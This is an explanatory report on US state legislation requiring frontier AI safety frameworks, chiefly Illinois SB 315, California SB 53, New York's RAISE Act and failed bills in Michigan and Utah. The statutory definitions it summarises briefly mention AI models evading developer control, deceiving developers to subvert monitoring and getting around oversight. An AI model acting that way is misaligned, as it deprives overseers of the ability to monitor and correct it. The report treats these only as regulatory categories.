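# Laws and bills requiring frontier AI safety frameworks outside California, New York and the European Union

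## What does it mean to write a safety framework into law?

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models states how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California and New York now require them from the largest developers, and the European Union has done something similar through its AI Act and a code of practice that fills in the details. Legislators in other US states, in Congress and in several other countries have tried to follow or have decided not to. Codification, meaning the step from voluntary practice to legal duty, can change a lot or only a little, depending on a few clauses.

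Suppose a developer called Acme worries about a model that can break into a well-defended company network with no human help. Its framework names that ability as a capability threshold. Before each release, Acme tests the model on twenty simulated networks and treats the threshold as crossed if the model takes over more than two. If that happens, Acme will apply a safeguard by offering the model's hacking skills only to vetted security firms and securing the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. It will not release the model until that safeguard is ready. Real frameworks are much longer and cover several dangers, but conditional promises like these are their core.

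Now suppose the model takes over five networks and Acme, with a rival about to launch, releases it anyway. If the framework is only company policy, Acme has broken a promise to the public but has not broken any AI law. Acme could also have set the bar so high, at nineteen networks out of twenty, that it could keep its promise and still protect nobody. A law may address only the first of these problems, both, or neither.

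### From company policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The practice spread to most of the industry in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a common set of promises. The UK government published these as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to its announcement, companies that had not already published frameworks would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

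The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, already contained much of the later legislative argument. Signatories promise to assess risks before they deploy a model, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they will stay below them. In the extreme, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also promise to say how outsiders take part in judging whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. The text contains no penalty. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but later American laws still leave each developer to choose its own.

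*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers developments through June 2026 and compiles several outside gradings of the voluntary system. In one of them, SaferAI, a group that rates risk management, gave the best company 34 percent. The exact figure deserves little weight because these groups use their own criteria, but California wrote a similar concern into law. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

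### The bill that failed and the law that passed

California's first attempt would have required far more. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 reached the governor in September 2024. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a large model and to build the means to shut the model down completely. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rented out computing power would also have had duties, including checking who their customers were.

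Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, warning that a bill aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" (*Los Angeles Times*, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is open to the same objection, since it also covers only very large models and puts its main duties only on companies with very large revenues. The industry's resistance to SB 1047, which CSIS describes, probably explains more of the change in design than the worry about small models does.

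SB 53 came out of a report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". It took effect on January 1, 2026, and it set the pattern that later bills copy or alter:

- A large developer writes a framework that covers ten listed topics, among them its risk thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models inside the company.
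- It publishes the framework on its website and reviews it at least once a year.
- It complies with the framework. This is the adherence duty.
- When it releases a model it publishes a transparency report, which summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
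- It may not silence or punish employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The usual American threshold for a "frontier model" is a training run of more than 10^26 FLOPs in total. SB 1047 also used a measure of speed, defining a computing cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that rate would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total. Its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

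SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. If the worst that Acme could foresee from its model was a break-in that injured 30 people and did $400 million in damage, the risk would fall outside the definition. So would harms that build up slowly over many incidents. The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly, counting the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury.

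New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law from California's SB 53, but amendments brought the two close together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning it with SB 53. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento effect", the influence of California's laws on other states. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the act still differs from SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of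 Financial Services, and that office can write further rules. The amended act has no whistleblower section. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU AI Act imposes four broadly worded duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents, and keep the models secure. The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains what those duties involve. CSIS notes that the code's safety chapter corresponds closely to the American bills.

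### How a bill becomes law in the United States

A legislator introduces a state bill in one chamber. A committee examines it and often amends it, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber goes through the same steps. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

SB 53 took most of a year to become law. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models*, shows that it was introduced on January 7, 2025, and passed the Senate on May 28 and the Assembly on September 12. The Assembly had changed the bill, so it went back to the Senate, which approved the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29. In New York, the governor's deal required a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to rewrite the act she had just signed.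 PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* shows that this bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 in January 2026 and became law on March 27.

Congress follows the same process, with the president in place of the governor. Bills that run out of time lapse, though many states with two-year sessions let them carry over into the second year. A bill's introduction alone is therefore weak evidence that it will become law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite estimates that state legislators had introduced at least 240 AI bills of all kinds in 2026 by February 1.

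### Four questions to ask of any measure

A law can require a developer to publish its framework or only to file it with an official. Publication lets researchers, journalists and rival companies read the promises and notice when a company weakens them, while filing informs only the regulator. SB 53 and RAISE both require publication, but they allow a developer to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

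SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework. In the first Acme story, the release after five captured networks would therefore be a violation, and California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. However, Acme may change its framework, even to make weaker promises, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Laws and bills differ in what checks they require from outside the company. An outsider could test the model itself, audit whether the company followed its framework (a compliance audit), or judge whether the framework was good enough to begin with (an adequacy assessment). SB 1047 required a yearly compliance audit. SB 53 and RAISE require developers only to describe their use of third parties, after lawmakers in both states dropped stricter clauses. Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, the law it passed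 in 2026. The EU Code calls for outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in how far they let the government act against an inadequate framework, as in the second Acme story, where the bar is nineteen networks out of twenty. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether Acme had taken reasonable care could have weighed the quality of its protocol, including how it compared with those of similar developers. SB 53 gives the state very little basis to act, since a framework that addresses all ten topics badly would seem to satisfy it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

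The voluntary Seoul commitments are stricter than the statutes in one respect, because signatories promise to hold back a model whose risks they cannot contain. SB 53 and RAISE contain no such rule, and New York's legislators removed one from an earlier draft. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic declined to release generally in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS argues, correctly, that no authority could have compelled that decision. However, under a law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, a developer that released a model in breach of its framework could be fined afterwards. The effect of such a law therefore depends largely on what the company chose to promise.

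### Where nine instruments agree

CSIS has made the widest comparison of these texts, covering nine: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, the Illinois law, bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a model framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. CSIS finds that they differ on what to govern but agree on how to govern a model. All nine have the developer write a framework, publish it at least in redacted or summarized form, and assess and mitigate risks.

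The texts differ in scope. SB 1047 covered companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and its AI Office can also apply them to smaller models. The American texts cover only weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and, in most cases, loss of control, while the EU Code adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A company that sells in Europe must therefore assess more risks and report more kinds of incident than one that operates only in the United States.

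The nine texts do agree, but they were not written independently. Six are American state bills whose drafters borrowed from one another, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan say the Massachusetts bill reproduces California's wording. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote its proposal to influence such bills. CSIS attributes the overlap to a small circle of companies and experts who worked on several texts at once, and rejects the idea that Brussels exported its rules. One of those experts, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code.

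The line between "how" and "what" is also less clear than the headline finding suggests. Outside evaluation is surely part of how one governs a model, but CSIS finds no clear agreement on it. The nine also do not agree on whether a developer must hold back a model that is too dangerous to release.

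## What does the Illinois law require, and how did it pass?

Illinois became the third state to require frontier AI safety frameworks on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its drafters took most of the text from California's SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the most notable additions are a mandatory outside audit, stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI regulation. The Illinois framework requirement begins two years after California's did.

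### The framework and the transparency report

The text that Pritzker signed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places the framework duty on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of them must write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The document has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

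- building national, international and industry standards into the framework
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
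- securing unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself internally so that staff actually carry out these processes
- managing risks from its own internal use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The requirement to "describe" is easy to meet. As in California, Acme, the invented developer from the previous section, could apparently satisfy it with a threshold of nineteen captured networks out of twenty. The rules on yearly review, publishing changes and redaction also follow California's.

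Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report is a short factual notice giving the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, as California also requires. It must provide these summaries in a machine-readable format, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists for Illinois but not for California or New York. Developers can meet the duty through the system cards that many already publish with new models.

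The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

### What developers must tell the state

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 15 days given in some accounts of these laws is California's deadline, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points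 out.

The short deadline applies to a narrow set of events. As in California, theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. This duty matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the transparency report is due only at deployment. The public will not see these summaries because the act exempts them, along with the incident reports, from the state's Freedom of Information Act. From January 2029, the agency must give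 the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the agency's costs. The statement lists the company's contacts and offices and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. It includes no information about the safety of any model. Developers must renew it every year.

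### Protection for employees

The act's main whistleblower section covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

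Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An Acme engineer who used it to report that managers had ignored the five captured networks would receive monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors, except any the engineer had accused, would see the disclosure and the company's response at least quarterly.

The legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from punishing any employee who, in good faith, discloses a violation of the new law. An accountant at Acme who found that the company had filed a false statement would have a remedy if Acme punished her for reporting it, even though her job doesn't involve safety.

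The act appears to contain a numbering mistake. Its list of records exempt from public disclosure includes employee reports made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers the act's relation to other laws. A court might well treat this as a mistake, but a correction would better protect employees who want their reports kept confidential.

### Which duties start in 2027 and which in 2028

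Published accounts disagree about the law's timetable. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gives January 1, 2028, as the date for the whole law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* mentions a delay only for the audit. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, puts "many substantive compliance obligations" in 2028.

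The act's last section sets an effective date of January 1, 2027. Developers' duties begin that day, except for the framework and audit requirements, which begin later.

| Duty | Who owes it | How often or how fast | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee | Large frontier developers | Yearly, and after material changes | January 1, 2027 |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time of deployment | January 1, 2027 |
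| Incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | January 1, 2027 |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | January 1, 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers, with an internal channel at large ones | Continuous | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly | January 1, 2028 |
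| Compliance audit | Large frontier developers | Yearly | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later |

The confusion probably comes from the late amendments, which postponed the heaviest duties without moving the act's effective date.

In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have one. These companies should already have frameworks because of California's law. The ban on false statements about compliance also has no delayed start. If Acme falsely claimed in March 2027 to be following its framework, the claim would seem to break Illinois law, even though Illinois could not yet require Acme to follow the framework.

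### The earlier and rival bills

HB 3506, an Illinois House bill that preceded SB 315, opens with findings that AI could bring large benefits but might also create "novel threats to public safety" without proper human control. Its wording closely follows the findings in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

State senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed SB 3312, a closer precursor to the law, on February 3, 2026. The bill had the same title as the eventual law and provided for frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026). It would also have created a consortium to develop a public cloud computing resource called ILCompute, a proposal that SB 315 does not include. The synopsis mentions no audit. Ten senators joined as co-sponsors, but the bill never came to a floor vote.

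The next day, February 4, Senator Bill Cunningham, also a Democrat, introduced a very different bill, SB 3444, PPC Land (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), it would have freed frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did over $1 billion in property damage. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026), quoting the magazine *WIRED*, says a developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or failed to publish safety, security and transparency reports on its website.

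Suppose Acme's model helped attackers shut down a hospital system and 150 patients died. If Acme had published its reports, the families would have had to show that it acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. SB 3444 used this immunity to give companies a strong incentive to publish safety documents.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic representative Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in a statement that Fortune quoted. SB 315, by contrast, expressly preserves injured people's existing rights and remedies under other laws, though it gives them no new right to sue over violations of the act.

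### Two weeks in May

SB 315, the bill that became law, entered the Senate in January 2025 as a set of technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. In May 2026 a floor amendment replaced the whole text with the AI measure. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, dates the measure's announcement to May 13. Both chambers had passed the bill two weeks later.

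The audit clause caused most of the argument. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained in committee that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Further amendments specified who could audit and what the audit report had to contain, added the disclosure statements and fees, and moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. Curran became a co-sponsor of the bill. Schweikert reports that the amendments followed recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

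The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026), a committee record, shows a 13 to 0 vote for the bill's second amendment on May 20, with both Curran and Cunningham in favor. The full Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 the next day. All five senators who voted no were Republicans, according to Dougherty. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27.

Trade groups were more critical. Ninia Linero of TechNet, which represents technology executives, told senators that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit an expensive burden for firms with few or no lawyers. This is a weak objection to the text that passed, because the audit applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. His objection to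 the definition of a frontier model was stronger. When a company modifies an existing model, the act counts the computation used to build the original, so a startup that adapts a very large open model might be covered. It would then have to produce the shorter transparency report, report incidents and provide the basic whistleblower protections, but it would not need a framework or an audit.

Anthropic and OpenAI both testified for the bill. In Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), Anthropic describes the bill as turning practices that leading labs already follow voluntarily into a baseline for all of them. OpenAI praised "reverse federalism", by which it meant states adopting complementary laws that lead towards a national framework. Lawmakers made a similar argument, estimating that California, New York and Illinois together account for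 roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

Illinois kept its audit requirement, while lawmakers in California and New York considered audits and dropped them. New York had initially passed a similar requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The bill's supporters mostly talked about federal inaction. Edly-Allen said that Illinois would not wait for Congress, and Pritzker blamed the inaction on special interests. This may explain why Illinois wanted a law, but it does not explain the audit clause, since legislators in California and New York faced the same inactive Congress. OpenAI's argument for matching state laws does not explain the clause either and, if anything, counts against it. Kudon used that argument to oppose the clause, saying that the three states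 were supposed to follow the same framework.

The record suggests other reasons, though these are inferences. One is that the Illinois act adds little cost for companies that already comply with California's and New York's laws. They can reuse most of that work, and Latham & Watkins expects the act to require no significant new spending for more than a year. Another is that the audit was postponed to 2028, which made it easier to accept and gave developers time to find auditors.

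The timing of the negotiations probably mattered as well. In New York, the governor negotiated a rewrite after the legislature had passed its bill, which gave opponents a second chance to weaken it. In Illinois, the Republicans and an agency in the governor's administration asked for their changes before the Senate voted, and Pritzker signaled on the evening of the House vote that he would sign the bill. That left little room for a later deal to remove the audit.

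Two leading developers also supported the bill, so opponents such as TechNet and the American Innovators Network could hardly claim that the audit was unworkable for those companies. OpenAI's support was probably not a retreat after the criticism of SB 3444, because it was promoting framework legislation in the same month that it publicly backed that bill's liability shield. Dougherty reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that April that Illinois could help lead on "aligned frameworks". OpenAI seems to have wanted both a framework law and a liability shield. SB 315 gave it the framework law, with an audit requirement, but no shield.

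## What happened to similar bills in other US states?

By the middle of 2026, Illinois was the only state to have followed California and New York in requiring frontier AI safety frameworks. Of the six state bills that CSIS compared in its review through June, only those from these three states had become law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan also list bills on the catastrophic risks of large models in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and a Vermont bill that partly overlaps with them. The Utah bill died in the Republican-controlled legislature, although its author was a Republican and no one voted against it in committee.

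| Bill | Design | Distinctive addition | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Near copy of California's SB 53 | None of substance | Early stage, June 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Close to the first version of New York's RAISE Act | Mandatory compliance audit | Cleared House Judiciary Committee, September 2025; back in committee, March 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Catastrophic-risk plan joined to a child-safety plan | Child protection plan and wider incident reporting | Reached the House floor, February 2026; filed among bills not passed, March 2026 |
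| Nebraska LB 1083 | Catastrophic-risk plan joined to a child-safety plan | Child protection plan | Pending, early 2026 |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Catastrophic-risk plan joined to a child-safety plan | Child protection plan | Pending, early 2026 |
| Vermont H.341 | Mixed | Rules for automated decisions as well as large models | Pending, early 2026 |

### Copies, stricter texts and child-safety plans

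The Massachusetts bill repeats California's wording. CSIS notes that, like SB 53, it only asks developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. A company that already complies in California would have almost nothing new to write, and the public would learn little that it could not already read on the companies' websites. The main gain would be that a second state could enforce the same promises.

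Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's HB 4668 on June 24, 2025, according to the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025). New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act that same month, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan find the Michigan bill closer to that first New York text than to California's. It would require developers to hire an outside auditor, and it would cover developers based on what they spend on models, not their revenue.

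Michigan's bill also has its own definition of "critical risk", which Gander Newsroom reports as a risk of death or serious harm to more than 100 people, or of more than $100 million in damage. Acme's imagined break-in, with 30 people injured and $400 million in damage, falls outside California's definition but would exceed Michigan's damage threshold. CSIS, however, says that all the current American bills set the damage threshold at $1 billion. Gander Newsroom's figure is probably more reliable, since its report describes this bill specifically.

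Lightner introduced a companion bill, HB 4667, that would create new felonies and mandatory prison sentences for the criminal use, development or distribution of AI systems. The Mackinac Center (2025), a Michigan think tank, criticized both bills together, predicting they would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. This is a weak argument against the framework bill, because none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in Michigan and the state therefore has little frontier development to lose.

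Less than three weeks after Lightner introduced the bill, Bloomberg Government published *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). The House Judiciary Committee reported the bill to the full House on September 11 (Michigan Legislature, *Journal of the House*, 2025). Lightner chaired that committee, so its approval is weaker evidence of support than it looks. LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* lists two more referrals, on September 18, 2025, and March 19, 2026, and no floor vote. CSIS judged in its review that the bill was not close to final approval. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends.

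The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills used most of California's structure and added a requirement for a second document, a plan for protecting children who use the company's chatbots. An Illinois bill, SB 3261, combined the child plan with an outside audit, but Illinois passed SB 315 instead. Pairing child protection with frontier safety has political appeal because many parents worry about what chatbots tell their children, and few voters have a view on model weights.

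Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 seems doubtful as a frontier law, though some summaries also count it as one. CSIS does not include it in its comparison of bills built around safety frameworks. Rules that protect whistleblowers at frontier companies would let an engineer safely report that their company had released a dangerous model, but would not by themselves require the company to publish or follow a safety framework.

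### What the Utah bill would have required

Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in the Utah House on January 20, 2026. He had managed technology sales at Workday and Google before joining the House in January 2025. In his first year there, he wrote the Utah Digital Choice Act, a law that lets people move their data between social media services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

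The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), in the version that went to the House floor, used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California. It would have required large developers to write, publish and comply with a "public safety plan", its term for a safety framework. The plan would have had to cover the same ten topics as a framework in California or Illinois. The bill did not require an audit, and its rules on outside evaluators and on changing the plan followed California's.

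The bill defined critical safety incidents more broadly than the laws in California and Illinois. Any unauthorized access to model weights, or accidental release of them, would have counted even if nobody was hurt. If a rival's spy had copied Acme's weights but not yet used them, Acme would have had 15 days to tell Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This is surely the more useful rule, because a government can do more about a theft before anyone uses the stolen model than after.

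Utah's bill would also have required large developers to send the office a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Illinois lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in Utah the developer would have needed the office's agreement.

Large frontier developers would have needed a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The chatbot did not have to run on a frontier model. A startup that had never trained a frontier model would not have needed a plan, however many teenagers used its product. This odd gap probably comes from attaching a child-safety measure to a frontier bill.

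The law usually judges harm partly by a person's state of mind, and nobody knows how to apply that to a chatbot. For harm to children, the bill therefore applied the standard a court would use for a human who behaved the same way. If that human would have intentionally or recklessly caused a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress, the event was a "child safety incident", and the bill required the company to report it within 15 days. A single severely distressed teenager would have been enough to require a report, so the office would probably have received many more reports about children than about catastrophes.

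The bill would have fined large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, with the money going into an account to fund enforcement. It would also have prohibited smaller frontier developers from making false statements about their risks, but they faced no fine for doing so because the penalty clause named only large developers. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

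### From the committee to the House floor

A House committee heard the bill on January 27. According to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026), Fiefia presented it alongside the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that also took part in the Illinois negotiations. Most speakers in favor came from parents' and children's organizations. The Abundance Institute and TechNet, the trade group that later criticized the Illinois audit, spoke against the bill. The minutes list no speaker from a frontier developer. The committee approved the bill 8 to 0, with two members absent.

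Rep. Doug Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, claimed in his announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (Utah Policy), that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill. A campaign's own polling figure deserves little weight, but the committee vote suggests that the bill was not controversial among the legislators who first examined it.

On the House floor, Fiefia cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide and whose family is suing OpenAI. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that Fiefia said the company had rushed its chatbot out to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. These are allegations, but they show why he thought a bill about children should require companies to follow such protocols.

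Then the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means holding it on the calendar without a vote. FastDemocracy dates this to February 5. The House never took the bill up again.

### The White House memo

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated February 12, states in a single sentence that the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and views it as "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda. It gives no legal argument and requests no amendment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the document, says it went to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate.

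The administration gave little further explanation. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when a reporter asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the motive, because David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had pushed to loosen limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China. Toscano considered those sales a much greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

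KUER also notes that the president's December 2025 executive order exempted child safety from the state laws he wanted Congress to override. Half of HB 286 concerned child safety, but a memo described the whole bill as unfixable. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said that regulation should be left to the states and that he would act against companies selling sexualized chatbots to children in Utah.

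Several accounts give the events in the wrong order. UPR puts the White House memo a few days before Snider's motion, but the bill had already been on hold for a week when the White House sent the memo. The White House may still have influenced the decision to stop work on the bill. A source told Axios in mid-February that officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him not to move the bill. Those conversations began at about the time the House stopped work on it, and possibly before. The same source said one official had told Fiefia that no change to the bill would satisfy the official.

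These accounts don't give Snider's own reason. House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that lawmakers would keep studying the legislation and that he understood the administration's concerns. Pressure from Washington may have caused the first delay, and it probably explains why the bill never came back, since the House still had three weeks to vote on it.

The bill moved from the floor calendar to the House Rules Committee on March 3, according to the bill tracker run by Better Utah, an advocacy group. BillTrack50 records that on March 6 the House filed it with the bills that had not passed. The bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast says it died there.

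### Why these bills failed

Short legislative sessions do not explain very well why these bills have not passed. HB 286 had about six and a half weeks between its introduction and its end, which is little time for a complicated bill, but Illinois passed SB 315 within two weeks of announcing its new text. Michigan's legislature has had its bill since June 2025 and has not passed it. A bill fails at the deadline when leaders do not want to schedule it, but the deadline does not explain their reluctance.

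Federal pressure clearly mattered in Utah, partly because Republicans run the state and had reasons to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president. The executive order had named only Colorado, and Axios observes that many people expected the administration to target Democratic states. White House opposition would have had much less influence in Illinois, where Democrats hold power. Federal pressure cannot explain every outcome, however, since Bloomberg Government described gridlock in Michigan seven months before the Utah memo.

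The effect of industry lobbying is harder to assess. TechNet opposed the bills in both Utah and Illinois and lost in Illinois, even though that bill was more demanding, so the presence of an industry opponent cannot explain the different outcomes. Anthropic and OpenAI testified in favor of the Illinois bill but did not do so at the Utah hearing. Legislators find it much easier to vote for a regulation when the companies it would regulate support it.

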